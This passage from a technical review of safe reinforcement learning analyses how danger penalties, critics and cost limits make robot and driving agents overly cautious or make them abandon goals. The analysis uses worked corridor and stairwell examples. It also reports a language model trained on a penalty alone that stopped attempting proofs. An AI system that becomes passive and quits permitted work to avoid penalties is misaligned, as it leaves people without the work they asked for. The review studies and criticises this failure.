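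To keep cost estimates from being too low, COX-Q pools the predictions of five critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs, and on some tasks it discards the lowest predictions. On five navigation tasks, Li and colleagues found that COX-Q's estimates were too low early in training, when agents exceeded their cost limits, but later converged to the costs the agents actually incurred. They conclude that when costs are rare, the main obstacle is underestimated cost rather than the way the agent explores. Agents trained with COX-Q's exploration, with ORAC's, and with no optimistic exploration performed about equally well on these tasks.

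However, this comparison covers only the places the agent visits, so the measured error can be zero while the danger estimate for a wrongly abandoned region remains far too high.

The cap on exploration may also keep the robot out of such a region, because it uses the critics' average prediction rather than the optimistic one. If that average is 0.25 for the short route and the limit is 0.10, the cap cuts off any exploratory shift before the robot commits to the route. Only the ordinary randomness in the robot's actions could then take it there.

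The driving experiments compare the drawbacks of the two kinds of exploration. A simulated car had to overtake a slow vehicle, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, and turn left at a T-junction. The figures below give the results in that order. A run timed out if the car had not reached its goal after 60 seconds.

| | Collisions in 2,000 tests | Timeouts in 2,000 tests | Unsafe events during training |
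|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1 / 1 / 17 | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 |
| ORAC-style exploration | 97 / 18 / 28 | 887 / 12 / 86 | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 12 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 |

The ORAC-style agent had two to three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q, yet it was more cautious afterwards. It failed to finish 44% of its overtaking runs in time and collided about as often as COX-Q, so its extra caution did not make it safer. Optimistic exploration evidently does not prevent excessive caution by itself, and many accidents during training may even contribute to it.

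The comparison has weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, and they had to write their own version of ORAC because its code was not available. None of the agents came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01 in overtaking. At a cost of 10 per unsafe event, that limit allows about one event per 1,000 runs, but COX-Q had about one per 20.

COX-Q doesn't need a safe policy or a model of the environment to start with, but as a result it incurs more than a thousand unsafe events in each scenario. Its limit on exploration also depends on the accuracy of its cost estimates. Li and colleagues state that their analysis assumes accurate estimates, and that the method doesn't effectively control the cost incurred during data collection when the critics lack data, especially early in training.

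### Exploring from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with more knowledge and aim for no violations at all. Their method, SOOPER, requires a policy that is already safe, though it may perform poorly. Such a policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent explores until exploring becomes too risky and then hands control to the safe policy. It may take a new action only if

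cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action followed by the safe policy < budget

Suppose the safe policy is to go round by the wall and the budget is 0.10. The robot proposes a step towards the stairwell. The estimated danger of taking that step and then returning to the wall is 0.02, and SOOPER adds 0.05 because its model has little data there. The total of 0.07 is under the budget, so the robot takes the step. One tile further, the total would be 0.13, so the safe policy takes over. Data from the first tile reduce the uncertainty, so the robot can go further on later trips.

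This rule avoids the overestimates of danger that a half-trained policy causes in an ordinary safety critic, because SOOPER estimates the tile's danger from what the safe policy, rather than the learner, would do next.

The agent also needs a reason to visit uncertain states. SOOPER trains its policy in a learned model of the environment, where falls do no damage, and adds a reward for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. When the safe policy would have to take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these takeovers only where it can earn more without them.

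Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its cost budget in every training episode. They also bound its total shortfall from the best permitted policy over *N* episodes by a quantity proportional to

Γ<sup>7/2</sup> × √*N*

Here Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about its environment. If Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of *N*, the average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, the agent cannot keep avoiding a region without justification if doing so lowers its reward, because the uncertainty that makes it avoid the region eventually shrinks.

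The guarantee depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The environment must change smoothly, with known limits on how sharply, and the agent's uncertainty about it must be well calibrated. The safe policy must meet the budget in every version of the environment that the designer considers possible, and from any state it must incur no more safety cost than the best permitted policy would. In practice, SOOPER measures its uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, a method the proof does not cover.

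SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the safe policy had learned in. It matched or outperformed the other methods that met the constraint. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its safe starting policy and stayed within the constraint.

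The budget applies to the expected total cost of an episode, so the agent can still have accidents if they are rare enough. The proof also assumes that each episode starts afresh. A robot that breaks when it falls needs two extensions that Wendl and colleagues leave to future work: limits on particular states, and the ability to learn from one continuous life without resets.

### When optimism is worth the risk

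The argument for optimistic exploration is that an exaggerated danger estimate does not correct itself. The robot needs evidence from the avoided region, and deliberately preferring uncertain places is a more efficient way to get it than random retests. This preference can also be selective. Instead of comparing the share of falls with the limit, the counting robot could compare an optimistic estimate, such as the lowest danger at which a result at least as bad as the observed one would still occur 5% of the time. After one fall in one crossing, this estimate is 0.05, so the robot tries again. After two falls in two crossings, it is 0.22, and the robot stops. With this rule, the robot would not abandon a route after a single early fall, but it would have to fall at least twice before abandoning a truly dangerous one.

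This works because the robot keeps track of how little it has seen. With neural critics, the only sign of limited experience is indirect: how much their estimates disagree. If all four critics overestimate the short route's danger at 0.25, the standard deviation is zero, and subtracting any multiple of it leaves the estimate at 0.25. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the reliability of this measure, since training all the critics on pooled predictions can make them too similar.

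The argument against optimism is strongest early in training, when critics tend to underestimate rare dangers. Optimism then lowers an estimate that is already too low, and the agent learns about the danger by having accidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an accident does. In a simulator, an accident wastes some computing time. On a real staircase, it may destroy the robot, and the 2 points that the short route gains per crossing would hardly make up for that.

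An agent can also get evidence about a region it avoids without choosing to go there. Rich and Gureckis's participants did better when they learned the outcomes of hives they had avoided, and *Hot Stove Effect* points out that people overcome the bias when friends or employers get them to do things they would otherwise avoid. Similarly, an operator could drive the robot along the stairwell, or the robot could learn from the records of another robot that uses the route. As with replayed failures, the critic would have to train on these data with falls included at their ordinary frequency.

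## Giving up when the penalty outweighs the goal

The robot that avoids the stairwell loses only 2 points a trip because it can still reach the door along the wall. When every route to a goal carries a penalty, an exaggerated danger estimate can make the agent give up the goal. This can happen even when the learning process works correctly. If the penalties add up to more than the goal is worth, quitting is the best policy for the reward the designer supplied, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy sooner.

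### Five cells and a goal worth 10

Suppose an agent stands at the mouth of a corridor. Five cells lead to a goal worth 10, and quitting is worth 0. On entering each cell, the agent pays a danger penalty of 20 times the cell's danger estimate. With no discounting, and a true risk small enough to ignore,

value of crossing = 10 − 20 × 5 × estimate

Crossing is worth 9 when the danger estimate is 0.01 per cell and −5 when it is 0.15. Crossing and quitting are worth the same at 0.10, so the agent quits at any higher estimate.

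A filter with a threshold of 0.20 would let the agent cross at an estimate of 0.15, because the filter checks each move separately. Penalties add up, so the agent tolerates less danger per cell as the corridor gets longer. With 50 cells, it quits at any estimate above 0.01. Discounting also lowers the break-even estimate, because the agent receives most of the penalties before it reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent quits the five-cell corridor at estimates above about 0.08.

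Whether the agent gives up also depends on how far it starts from the goal. At 0.15, the agent loses 3 points per cell, so it would gain 1 point by going on with three cells left but lose 2 with four left. A designer who tests the agent only close to its goal could miss the problem.

An agent can also give up when crossing is the better choice. With a danger estimate of 0.01, the penalties total only 1, but the agent has to reach the goal once to learn that it is worth 10. If an untrained agent is equally likely to go on or turn back before each cell, it crosses in an average of one attempt in 32. There is a 53% chance that it never reaches the goal in its first 20 attempts and so has experienced only penalties.

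Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use the term "inaction trap" for a model giving up because the penalty outweighs the goal. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and compared five kinds of reward in three runs each. When the reward consisted only of a penalty for invalid steps, the model's success fell to about zero in every run. When they added a reward for desired steps, success collapsed in two runs and reached 100% in the third. With the three kinds of reward that had no penalty, the model kept proving theorems in every run.

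The collapse under a lone penalty is expected, since a model that attempts nothing is never penalized. Penalties did not make agents passive when Li and Shi kept the reward for finishing the task. In a benchmark of command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive commands cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Success was near 10% with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about agents that usually finish their tasks. Another caveat is that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction. Li and Shi's penalties apply only to actions that a fixed rule can identify as forbidden, whereas a learned danger estimate can wrongly flag actions along a whole route.

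### The same risk charged five times

Accurate danger estimates can also make an agent quit. Suppose the last step before the goal carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the rest of the route is harmless. An accurate safety critic scores each of the five states before that step at 0.1, because the risky step is still ahead. The penalty is 20 × 0.1 = 2 points in each state, or 10 in total. The expected value of the goal is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so crossing is worth −1 and the agent quits.

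A single 2-point penalty for the danger would leave crossing worth 7 points. But the agent receives that penalty at each of its five steps of warning, which makes crossing worth −1. With four steps of warning, crossing would still be worth 1 point.

This is timidity by either standard the designer might have. If the failure limit is 0.10, the crossing is permitted and the agent's gap is 9. If the designer chose the weight of 20 because a catastrophe does 20 points of damage, the crossing is worth 7. Replacing the critic's estimates with the true danger, the test described earlier, would not help, because the estimates are already correct.

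The designer could keep the early warning and remove the repeated penalty by penalising only changes in the estimate. The agent would lose 2 points when the estimate rises from 0 to 0.1, and nothing while it stays there. After the risky step, it would regain the 2 points in nine cases out of ten, when the estimate falls back to 0, and lose another 18 in the tenth, when the estimate rises to 1. The average total penalty is 2 points.

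### Intrinsic fear

One early method, first published in 2016, penalizes the agent at every step in this way. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version. The method is meant to stop agents that use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return after each action so that the agent can take the best one, from forgetting past accidents. Once old accidents drop out of its replay buffer, a DQN agent gradually starts to repeat the same mistakes. A large negative reward for each accident does not help, because it drops out of the buffer along with the accident.

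Lipton and colleagues therefore train a second network, the fear model *F*, to predict the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, which they call the fear radius. The method works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the states within the fear radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all its states go into the danger buffer.
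2. After every move, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones.
3. The DQN trains towards a target that includes the penalty:

target = *r* + max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ · *F*(*s*′)

*Q* is the DQN's estimate of the return, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s*′. Lipton and colleagues call the penalty weight λ the fear factor and raise it gradually from zero early in training. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can store all of them.

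When a move ends the episode, the target is *r* − λ. This suits the environments in their paper, where they describe episodes as ending in failure. In the corridor, the same rule would also penalize an agent for reaching the goal, and with λ at 20, a goal reward of 10 would become a target of −10. A designer using the method on a task that ends in success has to apply the penalty only to catastrophes.

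The balanced batches can also inflate the fear scores, just as replaying too many failures inflates a safety critic's estimates. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips along the stairwell, each 100 steps long, and falls from tile C on 50 of them. With a fear radius of three, the danger buffer holds tiles A, B and C 50 times each, so tile A makes up a third of it. If the safe buffer holds every other step the robot took, tile A makes up just under 1% of that. A model that sees equal numbers from both buffers learns a score for tile A of

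0.333 ÷ (0.333 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.97

The true chance of a fall from tile A is 0.05. At a weight of 20, the robot would lose about 58 points on the three tiles, far more than the 8 it gets for the trip.

Lipton and colleagues found that a short fear radius could make fear useless in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, the model gave a warning only for the last five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save it. They settled on a radius of 20. In the better runs, the scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5, and they suspect that these graded scores taught the agent more than an abrupt alarm. But a wider radius also penalizes the agent more times for each danger. If 20 states instead of five precede the corridor's risky step, the penalties rise from 10 to 40.

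The other toy problem, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a slope where reward increases with height but going too far causes a fall. The DQN first learned a good policy, then switched to always moving uphill and kept falling. With a radius of 5 and a weight of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. An agent that replayed the catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did no better than the DQN on the toy problems.

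They also tested three Atari games with a radius of 5 and a weight of 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more than the DQN but died about as often. In Asteroids, it scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN explored at random for a few thousand episodes and scored nothing, while the fearful agent learned to cross. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the comparison was with a plain DQN. Freeway shows that a fear penalty need not make an agent give up, since the fearful agent learned to cross even though staying put would have been safe.

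### What the theorems guarantee

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear does little harm if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

loss in average reward ≤ λ × chance that the best policy is in the danger zone

The bound holds because applying the fear penalties to the best ordinary policy would lower its reward by at most the amount on the right. The policy that is best with penalties included must do at least as well under those penalties, and removing them cannot lower its reward.

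The guarantee is useful when the penalty weight is small. At a weight of 0.5, a policy that spends 1% of its time in the danger zone can lose at most 0.005 per step. At the weight of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the guarantee no longer limits the loss once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time there, because the permitted loss per step is then 1, the most that any policy can earn.

The theorem treats the danger zone as known. A learned fear model defines its own zone, and false alarms enlarge it. The same proof applies to a whole crossing if the right-hand side becomes λ times the sum of the fear scores along the best policy's route:

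| Corridor | Sum of scores on the route | Loss the bound allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in each cell | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 in each cell | 0.75 | 15 | 10 |
| One real risk of 10%, scored 0.1 in five states | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |

The bound still holds at 0.15 per cell, but it allows the agent to lose more than the goal is worth. If the false alarms covered only one of two routes, and the other had no alarms and a return of 8, the agent would lose only 2. When they cover the only route, the best policy has to pass through them, which violates the condition that it rarely enters the danger zone.

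A further theorem covers errors in the fear model. Suppose the model learns from *N* examples and the agent plans with the true discount. Lipton and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, the loss is at most proportional to

λ × (complexity of the fear model + a term for the confidence level) ÷ *N*

The complexity is the VC dimension, which measures the variety of patterns the model can fit. The loss should therefore approach zero as the number of examples grows.

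The proof averages the fear model's error over the states that the learned policy visits, and an agent that quits visits very few. Suppose the model correctly scores the corridor entrance at 0 but scores each cell inside at 0.15 instead of the correct 0.01. The agent quits at the entrance every time. The error on the states it visits is zero, so the theorem implies no loss, but with the correct scores the agent would have crossed and earned 9.

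The proof has a gap in the step that compares the correct and learned fear models on two policies, the one the agent learned and the one it would have learned from the correct model. For the second policy, the difference depends on errors inside the corridor, but the proof bounds it using errors at the corridor's mouth.

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues partly address this by adding a term for how much the visited states change from one update to the next, because the examples come from the previous policy. But an agent that quits every time visits the same states after every update, so this term is also zero. A valid bound would need to include the error on the route that a better policy takes, and an agent that has stopped taking that route collects no new examples from it.

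### Choosing the weight

The simplest way to keep agents from abandoning the goal is to reduce the penalty weight, but the right weight depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes agents that are penalized for proposing unsafe actions, which a safeguard then corrects. On a simulated quadrotor, only higher weights kept learning stable and reduced the number of corrections, but a low weight worked best on a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal.

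Sometimes no weight is right. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that starts at A or B with equal probability and should always reach a goal at the lowest cost. From A, it can reach a goal with reward 10 at a cost of 10, or one with reward 20 at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal with reward 20 at a cost of 30, or quit for nothing. The designer wants the cheaper goal from A and the only goal from B. An agent that maximises reward minus *w* times cost behaves as follows:

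| Weight *w* | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Takes the costlier goal | Reaches the goal |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | Takes the costlier goal | Quits |
| Above 1 | Takes the cheaper goal | Quits |

A cost budget does not solve the problem either. The desired policy costs 20 on average, but with a budget of 20 the agent takes the costlier goal from A and quits a third of the time from B. This earns an average reward of 16.7, compared with 15 for the desired policy. (So and colleagues give 23.33, which omits the factor of one half for B.)

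The example depends on the rewards. If every goal had a reward of 40, a weight of 1 would produce the desired policy. So and colleagues acknowledge that suitable rewards exist, but argue that the designer would have to know the best policy to choose them. This claim is too strong here, because a designer who knew only that no route's penalty exceeds 30 could have chosen 40.

In one of their experiments, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright using little energy, and no states were unsafe. Two standard algorithms reached the goal every time with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 10, they reached it in 31% and 21% of trials. But at the lower weight they used 98 and 156 units of energy, compared with 35 for the method that So and colleagues propose.

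*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a result that, if the penalty for breaking a safety constraint is large enough, the penalised problem has the same solutions as one that forbids breaking it. In a corridor with a safe way through, an agent penalised only for actual violations incurs no penalty in the safe cells, so even a very large penalty does not make it quit. If the only route carries a real 10% risk, crossing is worth 9 − 0.1 × penalty, and the agent quits once the penalty exceeds 90. Quitting is the right choice if the designer accepts no risk. If the penalty is based on estimated danger, false alarms cause penalties in safe cells too, and a larger penalty weight makes the agent quit sooner.

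Another option is to limit fear without penalizing it below the limit. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses fear as a soft regulator, with the agent seeking high task performance while keeping its average fear below a chosen level. A step that ends in an unsafe state also gets a large negative target, so that short-term reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

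A limit like this does not depend on the value of the goal, so the designer does not have to weigh fear against reward. But an agent can get around the limit if the average runs over all steps and waiting carries no penalty. For example, an agent that crosses five cells at 0.15 exceeds a limit of 0.10. If it then waits five steps in a safe place, its average falls to 0.075, which meets the limit without reducing its risk.

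### Reaching the goal as a requirement

The methods above reward the agent for reaching the goal, but a large enough penalty can cancel that reward. A method by So and colleagues instead makes reaching the goal a constraint and minimises cost among the policies that satisfy it. It adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state and searches for the smallest budget with which the agent can still reach the goal safely. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic.

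*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, extends the idea to environments with chance:

minimise expected cost subject to P(reach the goal without entering an unsafe state) ≥ *p*

This constraint applies in every state from which some policy can achieve *p*. In other states, the agent tries to maximize the probability of reaching the goal. An agent that quits has zero probability of reaching it, so it violates the constraint however small its penalty. In the corridor with a 10% risk, crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, so the agent has to cross when *p* is 0.5.

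To estimate the probability of reaching the goal safely, the method learns a value that is −*M* at the goal and +*M* in an unsafe state, where *M* is a fixed positive number. Elsewhere, the value is essentially the discounted average of the values that may come next. Dividing a negative value by −*M* gives a lower bound on the probability. Because of the discount, this bound shrinks as the goal gets farther away. For example, if a policy succeeds 95% of the time after 200 steps and otherwise runs out of time, a discount of 0.99 reduces its estimate to 0.95 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. The method would then treat a good policy as failing to meet the required probability of 0.5.

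The correction mentioned earlier divides this estimate by the average discount on successful runs, here 0.13, which brings it back to 0.95. The corrected estimate is less pessimistic, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

This value also determines when the agent prefers to stay put. Just before the corridor's risky step, it is −0.9*M* + 0.1*M* = −0.8*M*, ignoring one step of discounting. Staying put forever has a value of 0, so the agent prefers to cross whenever success is more likely than catastrophe. A designer with a failure limit of 0.10 would want it to stop at a much lower risk of catastrophe.

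The experiments used *p* = 0.5 on simulated robots and aircraft, and the cost was the effort of moving. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* reports that two competing methods, Sauté and CPPO, often kept costs low by failing the task and remaining in "safe but unproductive regions". A count of violations alone would rate such agents highly. The paper gives average costs for successful runs, failed runs and all runs, and from these three figures one can work out the share that succeeded:

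| Method | PointGoal: average cost | PointGoal: implied success | FixedWing: average cost | FixedWing: implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté | 74 | 39% | 44 | 36% |
| CPPO | 97 | 45% | 51 | 45% |
| RESPO, which limits average cost | 133 | 80% | 78 | 92% |
| Fixed penalty weight | 236 | 72% | 203 | 82% |
| Reach-avoid method | 62 | 79% | 37 | 89% |

In PointGoal, a simulated robot must reach a target, and in FixedWing, an aircraft must do the same. For the reach-avoid method, the implied shares agree with the paper's reported success rates of 78% and 89%. Sauté and CPPO had the lowest costs of the four competitors but succeeded in fewer than half of their runs. The reach-avoid method had lower costs than all four, although RESPO had slightly higher success rates.

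These figures do not separate giving up from accidents. The paper labels all the failed runs "unsafe", which does not fit its remark that the agents stayed in safe regions. The competing methods also had a cost budget equal to the reach-avoid method's average cost. This budget was especially strict for CPPO, which limits the worst outcomes rather than the average. Some of the abandonment may therefore reflect a budget that was too tight. A tight budget had this effect on the pendulum when So and colleagues tested a different algorithm, also called CPPO, that limits the average cost. It reached the goal in 67% of trials with a budget of a tenth of their own method's cost, and in every trial with a budget of a third.

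The clearest evidence that the requirement keeps agents from giving up comes from varying *p* on a hopping robot with random noise in its movements. With *p* at 0, the robot hardly moved, incurred very little cost and rarely reached the goal. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success at moderate cost. At 0.8 and above, cost rose sharply and success barely improved.

Requiring a success probability *p* of at least 0.5 still allows catastrophe in up to half of all attempts. To guarantee a failure limit of 0.10 through *p* alone, a designer would have to set it at 0.90, where the hopping robot lost much and gained little. At that setting, running out of time would also be treated as no better than falling. A designer who wants a robot to keep trying but rarely fall needs separate limits on the chance of missing the goal and the chance of catastrophe.

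## What experiments report about safety and task success

An agent that never moves causes no violations, so a safety method has to be judged on violations (the catastrophes the agent caused or the cost it accumulated), success rate and return together. Return cannot replace success rate, because many benchmarks reward an agent for getting closer to its goal even if it never gets there.

Thananjeyan and colleagues combine successes and violations in one number:

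ratio = (successes + 1) ÷ (violations + 1)

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. Suppose the designer accepts ten falls in 100 crossings and compares three robots:

| Robot | Reaches the door | Falls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crosses only on rare occasions | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Crosses every time | 90 | 10 | 8.3 |

The ratio of successes to violations is higher for the robot that hardly ever crosses, even though the one that always crosses stays within the limit and reaches the door ten times as often. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every algorithm to maximise this ratio, but they also report successes and violations separately, so readers can check whether an algorithm is too cautious.

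### Five robot tasks with a conservative critic

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their conservative critic on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze, and would die if they spent 25 steps in traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it in one task, and keep a block inside a marked rectangle in another. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk as fast as it could without falling.

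The experiments compared the method with four others, using four random seeds and a failure limit of 3%, though a caption in the appendix gives 5%. One learner ignored safety, and another lost 10 points for each catastrophe. The third was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to enforce the limit at every policy update. The last used 20 critics and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

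The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophes during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. The agent using it earned reward similar to or better than that of every other method, including the learner that ignored safety. CPO and the agent with 20 critics also ended with almost no failures, but the conservative agent reached that level much sooner.

An idle agent could not have matched an unconstrained agent's reward, so these results are evidence against severe overcaution. But caution required giving up little reward on these tasks. A catastrophe ended the episode and forfeited the reward from the remaining steps, so even the learner that ignored safety had a reason to avoid one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also plot only reward and failures, not how often the arm got its block to the goal.

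Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues present the slowdown as support for their convergence theorem, but the theorem predicts a negligible difference. Lowering the limit from 5% to zero adds only 0.05 to the constant *K* in their bound, which can be as large as 5,600. The filter is a likelier cause. With a limit of zero, the agent nearly always falls back on the least dangerous of its 100 candidate moves. That rule could have left the agent stuck, yet they report only slower learning. Perhaps the candidates become so similar as the policy settles that choosing the least dangerous one changes little.

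Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite a few times early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the errors of a critic that had learned little. When they gave the car's critic 1,000 recorded steps marked as safe or unsafe before training, the car's failures fell significantly.

They also had to help the walking robot, starting every method from a controller that already kept it standing because the task was so hard. They acknowledge that, without further assumptions, their approach will fail on tasks that are difficult to solve, for example because the robot is unstable, and they suggest starting with easier tasks. They do not say whether an agent on such a task would keep falling or stop trying. The difference matters for timidity because a robot that only stands still would satisfy any failure limit.

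### Tightening the threshold

In the lava world of Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent with the lower threshold took the detour. They show the two paths, which establishes that the threshold controls the route, but they give no fall rates or returns for either setting, so it is unclear whether the detour was worth taking.

Srinivasan and colleagues report a clearer case of excess caution with a simulated five-fingered hand that had to rotate a cube without dropping it. The critic learned from quarter turns, and the hand then had to make turns one and a half times as large. It dropped the cube less often than a hand trained without a critic but performed worse at the task, and they call it overly cautious. This is only partial evidence of excess caution, because the hand trained without a critic may have exceeded the failure limit.

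Two details of their method suggest how such caution arises. First, at the start of training, the critic rated most actions as likely to end in failure and rejected safe ones that would have raised the reward. To counter this, the researchers calculated the critic's training targets from the unfiltered policy's actions, even though the filtered policy collected the data. Second, when none of the sampled actions passed the filter, the agent took the one with the lowest danger estimate. This usually steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode, an effect similar to the freezing described earlier.

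Their usual threshold of 0.1 is also less strict than it looks, because the danger estimate discounts future failures by a factor of 0.7 per step. If an action is certain to lead to failure in seven steps, its danger estimate is 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so the filter allows it. The agent can therefore be too cautious about a nearby hazard and ignore one slightly further off.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on a task in which a simulated arm had to pull a red block from among others without toppling any. Over ten runs per setting, violations stayed fairly low and task performance held up across the range. Rival methods that used a penalty weight were more sensitive to its size.

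A tighter threshold does not always reduce success. In this task, the arm could succeed safely by nudging the red block away from the others before grasping it. The recovery policy also steers the arm back to a safer position, where it can try again, whereas a rule that picks the least dangerous move may leave it where it is. Training the critic beforehand on 20,000 recorded steps that included violations also helped. About 1,000 steps were enough for good performance, but results were much worse with fewer.

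Thananjeyan and colleagues' method had a ratio of task successes to safety violations 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's on six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations, so in those cases their problem was too little caution.

The filtered agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its danger estimates. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stopped crediting the task policy with the moves it had proposed, the arm rarely completed its task. Crediting proposed moves is therefore a less likely cause of the decline in Chen and colleagues' building experiment, although the two tasks have little in common.

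### Caution only where the critic is uncertain

In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025, revised February 2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that conservative critics reduce the differences between danger estimates. Suppose a robot can walk at the edge of a stairwell, where the chance of a fall is 0.05, or a metre away, where it is 0.01. If a critic adds 0.20 to both estimates, a filter with a threshold of 0.10 blocks both paths, but the estimated danger is still 0.04 lower farther from the edge. If a critic rates both paths at 0.25, the filter also blocks both, and the policy can't learn from the estimates which path is safer. A policy with continuous actions, such as steering, learns from how the estimated danger changes with the action.

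Inflated cost estimates reportedly have three consequences. The policy can't tell dangerous places from unfamiliar but safe ones. In places that are already safe, the inflated cost interferes with the pursuit of reward. When the penalty weight λ is high, the critic marks almost every action as unsafe and learning stalls. This last effect was not measured separately, and λ isn't used directly to train the critic, so it could affect the critic only through the policy's behaviour.

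Their remedy is to make the conservative adjustment depend on how uncertain the critic is. For each step in a training batch, they calculate

*u* = gᵀ ( Σ g<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub>ᵀ + δ*I* )⁻¹ g

Here *g* lists how much the critic's estimate for that step changes with each of the critic's parameters, the sum covers every step in the batch, *I* is the identity matrix, and δ is a tiny number that makes the matrix invertible. *u* is high when the other steps in the batch do little to determine the parameters the estimate depends on. If the critic were a table, *u* would be about 1 divided by the number of times the step occurs in the batch, so a step that occurs 50 times would have *u* = 0.02 and one that occurs once would have *u* = 1.

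They then set the weight of the conservative adjustment:

weight = log(1 + *u*) × (2 if the step's estimated cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

The common move gets a weight of 0.02 if its estimated cost is below average. The rare move gets 0.69, or 1.39 if its estimated cost is above average. The critic should therefore stay accurate where the robot has plenty of data and overestimate the cost where the robot has little data and the estimated cost is high.

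The adjustment compares the recorded action with actions drawn at random from everything the agent could do, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw them from the current policy. Bethell and colleagues offer a proof that random draws make the conservative term larger. However, their lower bound on the difference subtracts the logarithm of the number of draws, which is 4.2 for 64 draws. With that many draws, the bound is positive only if the riskiest actions' estimates are more than about four standard deviations above the lowest possible estimate.

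A more serious problem is that the printed training formula contradicts their description of it. The formula uses the same sign as conservative Q-learning, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse, so minimising it would lower the danger estimates for untried actions. This may be a misprint, and the method's published code could settle the matter. If the code follows the formula, the method makes the agent less cautious about unfamiliar actions, and good results would be evidence for optimism about danger rather than caution.

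Weighting alone does not reduce the critic's uncertainty, so Bethell and colleagues add a refinement step to stop unfamiliar regions from looking too dangerous forever:

1. After each update, select the most uncertain steps in the batch.
2. For each one, find the nearest recorded steps for which the critic is confident.
3. Average the costs of those neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, and move the critic's estimate towards that average.
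4. Penalise large changes, so that a bad average does little damage.

Suppose an uncertain step has a neighbour at distance 1 with a cost of 0.05 and another at distance 3 with a cost of 0.25. The nearer one counts three times as much, so the target is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10.

Averaging the neighbours' costs helps only if those costs include what happens later. The averaging formula uses the symbol that Bethell and colleagues use elsewhere for the cost of a single step. If it means the same thing here, a tile just before the stairwell would get a target near zero, because no fall happens on the tile itself. The refinement also works only on recorded steps, so it cannot correct the estimate for a route the robot has never tried.

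### Training results and the map of danger

Bethell and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks. In four of them, a car had to reach a goal or press the correct button among randomly placed hazards. In the other two, a robot arm had to reach a point without moving too fast or too jerkily, and a two-legged runner had to stay within a speed limit. They built every method on DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that does not account for safety, and trained each one five times.

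The new method had the highest training reward on four of the six tasks, including both button tasks. With 20 hazards on the way to the goal, its reward was 8.84 at an average cost of 5.05, compared with 8.65 and 5.28 for the conservative critic and 7.54 and 5.65 for a plain safety critic. All three exceeded the cost budget of 5, though the new method did so only slightly. The new method took about twice as long to train on this task as the other methods.

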